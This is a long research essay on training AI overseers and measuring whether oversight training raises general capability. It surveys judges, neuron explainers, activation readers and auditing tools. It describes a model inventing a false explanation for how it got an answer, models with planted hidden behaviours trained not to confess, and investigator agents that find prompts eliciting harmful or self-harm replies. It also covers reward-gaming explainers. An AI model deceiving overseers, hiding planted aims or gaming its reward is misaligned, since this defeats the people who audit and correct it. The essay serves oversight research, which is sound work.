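The simplest explanation is that a judge often has to solve the problem again. Suppose the problem is to add up the multiples of 3 from 1 to 50, and the proposed answer is 408. A judge who sees only the answer has to do the sum, but one who also sees the working, 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 3 × 136, just has to check two steps. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes such working as a path from the premises to the conclusion, which a judge only has to check.

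On this explanation, judging should teach solving best when the judge can't see the reasoning behind an answer. Chen and colleagues seem to have given their judges the problem and the answer but not the reasoning. Rewarding correct verdicts would then, in effect, reward the judges for solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. The explanation also fits the null result in coding, because a judge can trace what a complete program does without writing another.

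A model can learn to judge answers accurately and still be very unlikely to produce correct ones, if they are easy to check but very hard to find. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for one kind of judge, which scores an answer by how much training has raised the model's probability of writing it. Although this judge uses the same probabilities to score answers and to write them, it can judge accurately even if training raises its chance of writing a correct answer by no more than a constant factor. If the original model would find a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, and the factor is 10, the judge will still need about 100 billion attempts.

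The accompanying experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. A model with a billion parameters learned to recognise them without learning to produce them. This judge gives a score without first reasoning in words, so it cannot practise solving problems while judging them. Most of the judges that improved at other tasks reasoned in words before giving a verdict.

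This suggests that the reasoning may be what transfers, and Liu and colleagues found some evidence for it. They trained Qwen to judge actions, then to imitate experts, and finally to complete tasks for reward. It scored 34.6 on ScienceWorld, compared with 30.5 without the judging stage. When they told the judge to choose without reasoning, the final score was 28.1, so the benefit of judging disappeared. But comparing actions can also help without reasoning, since a different method that simply made the expert's action more probable than the alternative reached 33.6.

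The training may instead just teach the model to reason at length before answering, whatever it is judging. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by rewarding a copy of their image model only for using the reasoning format. That copy averaged about 54.0 on the 22 tests other than judging, compared with 53.7 for the original model and 56.4 for the judge, so the format accounts for roughly a tenth of the judge's gain. Length does not explain the results in mathematics either. The judge that Duo and colleagues trained wrote about as much as its starting checkpoint on maths problems, and slightly less on other subjects.

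The format-only model lacked practice at comparing answers with pictures. Wang and colleagues think this practice teaches a model to look more carefully, since the worse answer often mentions something that isn't in the picture. In one of their examples, a chart showed that *Black Panther* earned about $700 million in North America in 2018 and *Avengers: Infinity War* about $679 million. The original model picked *Avengers* as the highest earner. A judge-trained model read both figures and answered correctly.

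None of these controls rules out the possibility that almost any reinforcement learning would have helped. Duo and colleagues mention earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards. A good test would be to train a judge on random labels and see how much of the gain remains. If most of it remained, the gain would probably come from eliciting capability the model already had.

### Finding one's own mistakes

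A model trained to judge may also solve problems better because it catches its own errors as it works. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,545 maths problems. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the beginnings of solutions to include mistakes, then asked their models to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer considerably more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve.

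Liu and colleagues describe similar behaviour in their household judge when it answered a physics question about a particle at rest that decays into two others. The products share 33.9 MeV of kinetic energy. After working out an answer, the judge went back through the options and ruled out those whose energies didn't add up to that total. The original model did the derivation but not the systematic check. A single example can't show that the habit came from judging household actions, but it illustrates how practice at finding faults could help in an unrelated subject.

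Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the source of this ability inside models. They inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. In one case the error led the written reasoning to a price of $20, but the model still gave the correct final answer of $18. It had evidently detected the error, although its written reasoning never mentioned one. Three of the models reached the correct answer in this way on 55% to 78% of a set of school maths problems.

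Phan and colleagues then recorded the models' activations, written h, while they gave correct final answers with and without an inserted error. They averaged the difference over 1,000 questions to get what they call a critique vector:

v = average of (h with the error − h without the error)

They could then add a multiple of v to a model's activations while it worked on something else:

new h = h + α × v

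With a positive α, the models became better at identifying mistakes. They also got more final answers right when the researchers made them reason for longer. With a negative α, both abilities got worse.

This is good evidence that finding errors and solving problems use some of the same mechanisms, at least in models that already reason at length. If so, training that strengthens those mechanisms for one purpose should also help with the other. But Phan and colleagues did not train any judges, so it remains a guess that training a model to judge works by strengthening v. The vector may also be less specific than its name implies. In the largest model, it favours the words "Wait", "but" and "however", which suggests a general readiness to stop and reconsider.

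### From these judges to AI overseers

Nearly all of these models judged whether an answer was right or an action was sensible. None looked for deception, hidden aims or the causes of a model's behaviour, or examined another model's internals. The Qwen observer did work of this kind, but its experimenters deliberately held the assistant's other behaviour constant, which would have hidden any transfer. The explanations of transfer give some reason to expect less of it from such work, because judging mathematics gives a model practice at mathematics, while describing neurons mostly gives it practice at describing neurons. But an overseer that reviews an agent's transcripts for sabotage would have to work out what an honest agent would have done, which is much closer to judging actions in ALFWorld.

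The models were also small by current standards, with at most 30 billion parameters, and the training was short. The experiments don't show whether, over a run as long as the one Transluce plans, transfer would keep growing, level off, or reverse as it began to do in the image judge.

There is some evidence that transfer shrinks when the starting checkpoint has already had a lot of practice at solving. Wang and colleagues gave the same judge training to a version of their image model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. Its average score on the non-judging tests rose from 56.7 to 57.5, less than a third of the original model's gain. An overseer built from a frontier model, which has had far more of this practice, might gain very little general capability from learning to judge, though it would already have a great deal.

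## How to measure whether an overseer's general capability has risen

Measuring how oversight training affected an overseer's general capability requires a control model as well as the overseer's scores before and after training, because almost any further training can change a model's scores, and so can a new prompt or a different random seed. The test also needs enough questions to detect a small rise.

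### The design

Suppose a developer wants an overseer that finds sabotage in the transcripts of AI agents. The measurement would go as follows:

1. Save the starting checkpoint. Before training begins, choose the tests and decide how small a rise would be negligible.
2. Train one copy of the checkpoint on oversight. Train another copy, the control, with the same method and computing power on unrelated data, such as sorting news stories by subject.
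3. Test all three models on tasks far from oversight that neither kind of training included, such as mathematics, science and long tasks on a computer.
4. Put the same effort into capability elicitation for each model.
5. Report the gain in oversight beside the gains in everything else.

These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| | Starting checkpoint | Control | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
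| Finding sabotage | 40 | 41 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| Agent tasks | 20 | 21 | 24 |

The overseer gained 4 points in mathematics, but the control gained 3, so most of that gain would probably have come from any further training. On agent tasks the overseer gained 4 points and the control only 1, which suggests that something in the oversight data was responsible. The overseer is more capable than its starting checkpoint in both areas, whatever the cause, so it would be false to report no gain in either. Comparing the overseer with the control helps the developer judge whether different oversight data might avoid the rise. Scores can also vary by chance from one training run to another, so the developer should repeat both kinds of training with different random seeds.

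*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks on the measurement. Comparing two samples from the same model should show no change, and comparing models with a known difference should detect that difference.

Equal elicitation matters because an untrained model often does badly for trivial reasons. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. If training merely made this model less sensitive to its prompt, a developer could mistake the higher score for a gain in mathematical ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model with supposedly better reasoning should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt. The trained overseer needs equally careful elicitation, since it may have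 learned to criticise every question instead of answering it.

The scoring has to stay the same too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Why "no significant change" does not mean "no rise"

If the overseer's scores don't differ significantly from the checkpoint's, the developer can't conclude that capability stayed the same, because a test with few questions can miss a real rise. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect as a common mistake. He recommends that researchers instead declare the smallest effect that would matter and test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

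Suppose the developer wants to rule out a rise of 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. The largest rise compatible with the data is

observed change + 1.645 × standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the observed change. If the observed change is zero, the standard error must be at most 1 / 1.645, or 0.61 points.

Both models answer the same questions, so the error in the difference between their scores comes only from questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of n questions, the standard error is about √(d / n). If d is 10%, the developer needs about 0.10 / 0.0061², or 2,700, questions to reach a standard error of 0.0061.

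Even then, the attempt would fail half the time. If the true change is zero, the observed change will be above zero about half the time by chance, and the upper limit will exceed 1 point. Singh gives the formula for an 80% chance of success:

n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)²

With 10% disagreement and a margin of 1 point (0.01), this comes to about 6,200 questions. The table shows how the number depends on both quantities.

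| Questions on which the models disagree | To rule out a 1-point rise | 2-point rise | 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 1,370 |

These figures assume the true change is zero. If capability had risen by half a point, ruling out a one-point rise would take four times as many questions.

Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases and found a median disagreement of 12%. Oversight training may well change a model more than compression does. Models can also disagree when their overall scores are similar. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems but disagreed on nearly 18% of them.

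Many published results rest on much smaller tests. The AIME has only 30 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a single score p on n questions as √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 7.3 points for a model that gets 20% of the AIME right. If a checkpoint and an overseer both scored 20% in separate runs, and the developer compared only their total scores, the result would be compatible with a true rise of 17 points.

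In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such scores vary. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. They also retested models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning and found no significant improvement.

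Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times. This averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. In one of Miller's examples, which uses a 198-question test, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, which is still far too large for this purpose.

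Liu and colleagues' household judge solved four more MATH-500 problems than its checkpoint did. By the same arithmetic, that gain is compatible with a true rise of about 3 points if the two disagreed on 10% of the problems.

Agentic ability is the hardest to test this way, because agent tasks are slow to run and expensive to write. If a developer used 300 tasks and the results before and after training differed on 10% of them, an unchanged overall score would rule out only rises of more than about 3 points. The uncertainty is therefore likely to be largest for agentic ability, which is the skill that matters most to safety.

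### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded particular wrong answers.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in Python code, which it wrote but could not run. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28% of the others. After training, more than 90% included it. The researchers think the training algorithm strengthens whatever a model already tends to do.

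The switch to code can't be the whole explanation. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes another possibility, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, most of the gain from random rewards vanished. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open.

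Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that some partly trained versions of an OLMo model also reached high accuracy this way, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

This is a serious concern for the evidence on judges, because most of those judges were Qwen models. In the example, a second control trained on the same transcripts with random labels would show how much of the overseer's gain comes from this. Repeating the experiment with another family of models, and using tests written after the models' training data was collected, would also help. The problem may be smaller for overseers built from finished commercial models, since Shao and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning hardly improved under almost any reward.

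### New ability or easier access to old ability

Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to distinguish new ability from elicitation. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raised the per-attempt chance from 2% to 50% would show a large gain when the model is allowed one attempt and a small gain when it is allowed 128. If the per-attempt chance had started at zero, the gain would be large in both cases.

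In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models this way before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better at one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and then overtook them. On one maths test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school maths problems that an untrained model rarely got right and found valid reasoning for 24.

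Training on reasoning written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same contrast on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score by 9 points at one attempt but only 0.2 at ten, while training on a stronger model's reasoning raised another model's score by 5.7 points at one attempt and 13.5 at ten. This is another reason to avoid training on critiques from a stronger model.

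Reinforcement learning may add more to agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. In the hardest group of questions, the model had to use the result of one search to choose the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the untrained model solved 77 of 100 and the trained one 81. With one attempt they scored almost the same, so the gain was not just in reliability. However, the difference comes from only six questions, five that only the trained model solved and one that only the untrained model solved. If each of the six were equally likely to go either way, at least five would favour training about 11% of the time.

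If an overseer's gain shrinks as the number of attempts per task rises, this suggests that oversight training elicited existing ability. Such a gain can still be dangerous because it makes the model more reliable. An agent that must complete 20 steps in a row succeeds 12% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of working, and 82% of the time if each step has a 99% chance. Somebody using an agent to break into a bank may also get only one attempt. The developer should therefore report results for many attempts and for a single attempt, since the single-attempt results help show whether the overseer's capability is below a dangerous level.

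### One general factor behind many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this pattern in *Safetywashing* to ask whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability. They converted 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks to a common scale, then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

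Ren and colleagues next compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which tests how well people would like a chatbot's replies, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore raise the MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. A higher score on an oversight benchmark could likewise come from greater general capability and be mistaken for better oversight skill.

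The pattern has lasted. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component captured 79% of the variation across 12 benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

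An index like this helps in judging whether an overseer is "below danger", because it compares the overseer with models whose risks people already know something about. But it works well because most models' skills rise together, and a specialised overseer's might not. Two overseers with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to act as agents, so the developer should report the agentic tests separately.

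Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve a model at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together because developers work on all of them. Steinhardt's hopes for specialised overseers are much more plausible in the contingent world.

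Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a smaller second component of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. For their general level, these models were unusually good at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and some advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Benchmark scores from many models can't show whether the contingent explanation is right, because they would look much the same if it were wrong. Training one skill and measuring the others is a more direct test.

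### Whether an oversight score adds anything to general capability

Suppose a benchmark measures how often models find hidden aims in other models. A researcher can test what it adds by fitting a line across ordinary models:

oversight score = a + b × capability score + remainder

If b is 0.8, oversight scores are typically 0.8 points higher for each additional point of capability. Suppose training then raises an overseer's capability from 140 to 142 and its oversight score from 50 to 70. The rise in capability would account for 1.6 of the 20 points, and the other 18.4 would be specific to oversight.

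The remainder could also be noise. To check, the researcher can calculate it for several oversight tests and see whether the same models stand out on all of them. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) did something similar for 12 benchmarks of how well models understand the physical world. Roughly half of the agreement between these benchmarks came from general capability. If oversight tests still agreed after correcting for general capability, that would be fairly good evidence of a distinct skill.

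Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can make separate skills look like one. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates will tend to have higher correlations. Zhu therefore removes the trend over time from every benchmark before checking whether the new one forms a factor of its own. Zhu also predicts each model's score on the new benchmark from its scores on the others, first using a single average and then using several separate factors. If the separate factors predict better, the average leaves out information relevant to the new benchmark.

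The two checks can disagree. Zhu applied them to four benchmarks of paid work and tool use. The benchmarks didn't form a separate factor, but several factors explained 81% of the variation in their scores, compared with 77% for a single average. A benchmark for a skill that the others don't test at all needs outside evidence. For oversight, researchers could check whether an oversight score predicts success at finding planted flaws in new subject models.

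### How little training turns an overseer into an agent

An overseer may score badly on agent tasks only because it hasn't been trained on them recently. By Bowman and colleagues' definition, it would still be capable of them. The developer can test for this by training the starting checkpoint, the control and the overseer as agents, using the same methods and increasing amounts of data. It can then report how much training each model needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

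Suppose the checkpoint needs 10,000 examples to become an agent, the control 9,000 and the overseer 2,000. Oversight training would then have replaced most of the examples needed, even if all three models scored equally poorly at the start. The claim of "no gain" depends on this comparison with the checkpoint. For "below danger", the absolute number of examples matters more, because a thief with the overseer's weights could easily obtain 2,000. An overseer built from a frontier model might need none.

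The experiment by Zhai and colleagues shows why the developer should try more than one method. Reinforcement learning on 200 questions raised the number of hard search questions the model could solve from 77 to 81. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same questions reduced the number to 73. A developer who tried only imitation would have concluded that the model was difficult to improve. Even if every method fails, somebody may later find one that works, so the test gives an upper limit on the effort needed for conversion but doesn't guarantee safety.

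### What developers report

Researchers have already carried out parts of this design, mostly on small judges. Wang and colleagues' format-only model was a rough control. Duo and colleagues later trained their judge to solve problems, which amounted to a fine-tuning test for mathematics. Liu and colleagues came closest to a fine-tuning test for agents when they trained their judge to imitate experts.

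Most of these researchers hoped for a rise, so they had little reason to state a margin for ruling one out. The experiment that trained the Qwen observer did include a check of general capability, but its purpose was to detect losses.

Transluce's July plan contained no such measure either, although the models in its early stages are small enough that training a few controls would take little compute.

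## Can a small specialist oversee better than a larger general model?

Specialised models have beaten general ones at a few oversight tasks, most of which involve reading another model's internals. Steinhardt's main example is the neuron explainer, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steinhardt writes that it outperformed GPT-4, but the published comparison is with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model.

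### Describing neurons

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they collected the text excerpts on which it fired most strongly. An explainer model read 10 to 20 of these and wrote a description. A second model, the simulator, used the description to predict the neuron's activity, from 0 to 10, on each word of new text. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

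Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines. These invented figures show how two descriptions would score on one sentence:

| | Submissions | are | due | September | 1st | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "due dates and deadlines" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "formal language" | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.22 |

One of Llama's real neurons fires on fragments such as the "ab" in "stab". A description that listed several such fragments scored 0.86, while one about technical information scored 0.01. The new text used for scoring included some random passages, which lower the score of a description vague enough to fit everything.

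To train the explainer, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions per neuron for 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring ones. They then trained Llama on the improved model's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons. The Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that a small model can match a general one at a narrow task after training. But the training descriptions came from a general model, so part of the specialist's skill came from general capability.

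OpenAI's earlier *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. The average score was 0.151, far below what Choi and colleagues report, but the two projects studied different models and used different test text, so we can't tell from their scores which explainer is better.

Among models without special training, the more capable ones seem to write better descriptions. OpenAI found that scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, and EleutherAI found that open models did somewhat worse than closed ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General models have improved a great deal since 2024, and newer methods use them differently. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several agents to propose descriptions, break them into parts and revise them in response to the neuron's activity. A frontier model from 2026 might well outperform the 2024 explainer,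 but there seems to be no published comparison.

A small explainer would still be cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million internal features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model has millions of features to describe, a cheaper overseer that is nearly as good may be the better choice.

The explainer may also have learned to write descriptions that the simulator scores highly but that don't help people. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned the simulator on machine-written descriptions, and they warn that it could reward wording that means little to people. Steinhardt has acknowledged that this is probably happening to some extent. In a test on 100 neurons, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer averaged 0.61 and a human expert averaged 0.55. With a simulator that had no such fine-tuning, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so most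 of the lead remained. However, the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert wrote about three descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that the explainer writes better descriptions with the same number of attempts.

### Searching for bad behaviour

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained versions of Llama-3.1 8B as investigators that find prompts to make a subject model reply in a chosen way. They first collected the subject model's replies to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. The investigator then generated several prompts for each target reply, and training favoured those that made that reply most likely. Later rounds penalised prompts similar to those already found, so that the investigator would produce new approaches.

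In one test, the investigator had to make the subject state common misconceptions, such as that the colour red angers bulls. For that one, it asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the subject replied that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull to charge. A judge model decided whether each reply supported the misconception. With 25 attempts per target, the investigator succeeded on 85% of the misconceptions. It succeeded on 81% of a second set of targets, taken from descriptions of personality disorders in a psychiatric manual. It had already reached 82% and 76% after only the first stage of training, so most of its success didn't depend on the judge's rewards.

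These figures come from comparing the investigator with its own earlier versions. Li and colleagues didn't give a larger general model the same targets and number of attempts, so the results can't show that the investigator was better.

An overseer can be smaller than its subject. Investigators with only one billion parameters learned to find prompts that got harmful replies from the 8-billion-parameter model. Prompts found against that model also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 98% of 50 harmful requests. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same method succeeded on at most 28%. A small overseer may therefore struggle more with a subject from another family, although these investigators were not trained against the closed models.

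Some of the successes may reflect a lenient judge. One target was the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of having been bitten, and the subject continued it with an explanation of how vampire saliva alters DNA. The reply supports the belief, but it reads more like fiction than a mistake. The judge for these tests was the same Llama model as the subject. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues added a separate judge to the reward because they worried that the investigator would get credit for replies that weren't really harmful.

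A judge's verdict is much less helpful when the behaviour is rare. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 100,000 replies, an investigator that samples ten replies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving any reward. Neil Chowdhury and others at Transluce used a second model to propose replies that show the behaviour. Schwettmann explains that this gives a smoother reward, a lower bound on the subject model's tendency to behave that way. A prompt that raises the chance of a bad reply from one in a billion to one in a million can then receive a higher reward, even though an ordinary sample would be unlikely to contain a bad reply in either case.

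The subjects of the 40-million-token search that Steinhardt cites included DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5 families, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, and the prompts that led some of them to encourage self-harm seemed ordinary. People can check such findings for themselves, which makes the findings strong evidence that trained investigators are useful. Testing whether the special training was necessary would require giving a frontier model the same reward signal and search budget.

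### Predictive Concept Decoders

A model's activations are lists of numbers that rarely appear in training data, so general models get little practice reading them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part system trained to do this. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a few concepts, and a decoder uses those concepts to answer questions about the model.

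For each word or piece of a word, the encoder calculates

a′ = E × TopK(W × a + b)

Here a is the activation, W holds 32,768 directions that serve as concepts, and b is a set of learned adjustments. TopK keeps the 16 strongest concepts and sets the rest to zero. E turns those 16 back into numbers that the decoder can use. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many questions.

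Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on web text divided into short consecutive segments. The subject, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the first two segments. The encoder passed on concepts from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. If the second segment described a ship leaving harbour, concepts related to the sea would help. The decoder, which began as a copy of the subject, then learned to answer questions about what the subject assumed about its users, such as whether they were married.

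In one test, the researchers asked the subject for large prime numbers that it hadn't memorised, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they later asked whether it had used a shortcut, the subject tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick, which it had made up. The decoder was much more likely to report that the subject had been given the answer. It did best without the encoder's compression, and LatentQA, an earlier design with no encoder, did almost as well.

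The researchers also tricked the subject into giving dangerous instructions, then asked the decoder what the subject was thinking about. For one kind of trick, the decoder recognised the dangerous request 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. For another, removing compression more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

In both tests the competitors were LatentQA and the subject itself. A larger general model would have been a much stronger competitor, because the hint was written in plain words in the user's message and anyone who read the conversation could have reported it. The researchers also relied on a general model, GPT-5-mini, to recognise which of the subject's replies contained dangerous instructions. The results show that reading activations can be better than asking an eight-billion-parameter model to explain itself, but not that it is better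 than having a capable model read the transcript.

Activations could be more valuable when the text doesn't reveal the answer. When the subject refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually concern for the user's safety. When asked whether the subject was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept connected with legal matters was among the most active. Legal liability might be the subject's real reason for refusing, or legal concepts might appear only because the requests involved crimes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily test which is true.

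The decoder had little opportunity to exploit a scorer, because it was trained mainly to predict real text and never on GPT-5-mini's verdicts. Scaling may be a bigger problem. The concepts became easier to interpret with more training, but the gains began to level off after about 100 million tokens. Transluce's later plan for an overseer calls for about 10,000 times as many tokens, although with a different training objective.

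### Questioning activations directly

Activation oracles, unlike Predictive Concept Decoders, read activations without first turning them into concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several oracles on about a million examples each. The examples were a mix of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and prompts to predict nearby words. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took only the equivalent of ten hours on one modern GPU.

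The oracles' test subjects were models with planted secrets. In one set, each subject gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method of reading a model's internals. In another set, the subject follows a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best existing method. Methods that only prompt the subject and read its replies did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret. The oracle's training included no activations from models with planted secrets, so the results are good evidence of transfer from simple oversight tasks to harder ones.

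More varied training helped too. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of example. This supports Steinhardt's hope that training on one oversight task will improve performance on others. The results don't show whether the oracles also became better at anything else.

An activation oracle may appear to read a model's thoughts when it is only reconstructing the text the model has just read. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. If the model reads a cheerful film review, an oracle could recover some of the words from the activations and infer the mood from them. A person could infer the mood more easily from the transcript.

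*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of a related kind of activation reader on three models with different secret words. All three models were given the same text, but the reader gave a different answer for each, so the differences must have come from the models' internals. The reader had trained only on the original model, before anyone added the secrets. That matters for outside auditors, because training a new reader for every modified copy of a model would cost more than the audit.

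A reader built from its subject may share the subject's blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment with very small models, some with a planted preference for Italian food and others with a fixation on submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model missed the food preference but caught the submarine fixation, and an oracle built on a submarine model did the opposite. Perhaps each oracle treated its own quirk as normal. But the Qwen observer benefited from sharing its subject's weights, so a developer may have to choose between better access to the subject's internal states and a more independent view of them.

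Anthropic researchers have since removed the need for questions and labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method in which one model describes an activation in English and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction receives a higher reward. General models still provide much of the starting skill. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the describer is a complete copy of the model whose activations it describes, and that the describer and the reconstructor both first learn from summaries written by Claude.

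A description can help the second model reconstruct an activation and still mislead a person. For example, it might contain a false statement that happens to work as a signal between the two models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, showed that a hint had misled the subject, or exposed a silent fabrication. Every test result improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. One would expect this if the describer eventually learned to increase its reward at the expense of the audit, although other explanations are possible. They also found ways to reduce the number of false claims.

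### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In a real audit, someone has to decide what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. One version praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests.

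The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model. It could always chat with the subject, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts, run them on the subject and return all the results. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools for reading or altering the subject's internals, including activation oracles, helped with some subjects but did worse overall. On the subjects trained most strongly not to confess, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average.

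In one version of a subject with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with the best prompting tools. The oracle was useful here, but varied prompts worked at least as well and didn't require access to the subject's internals.

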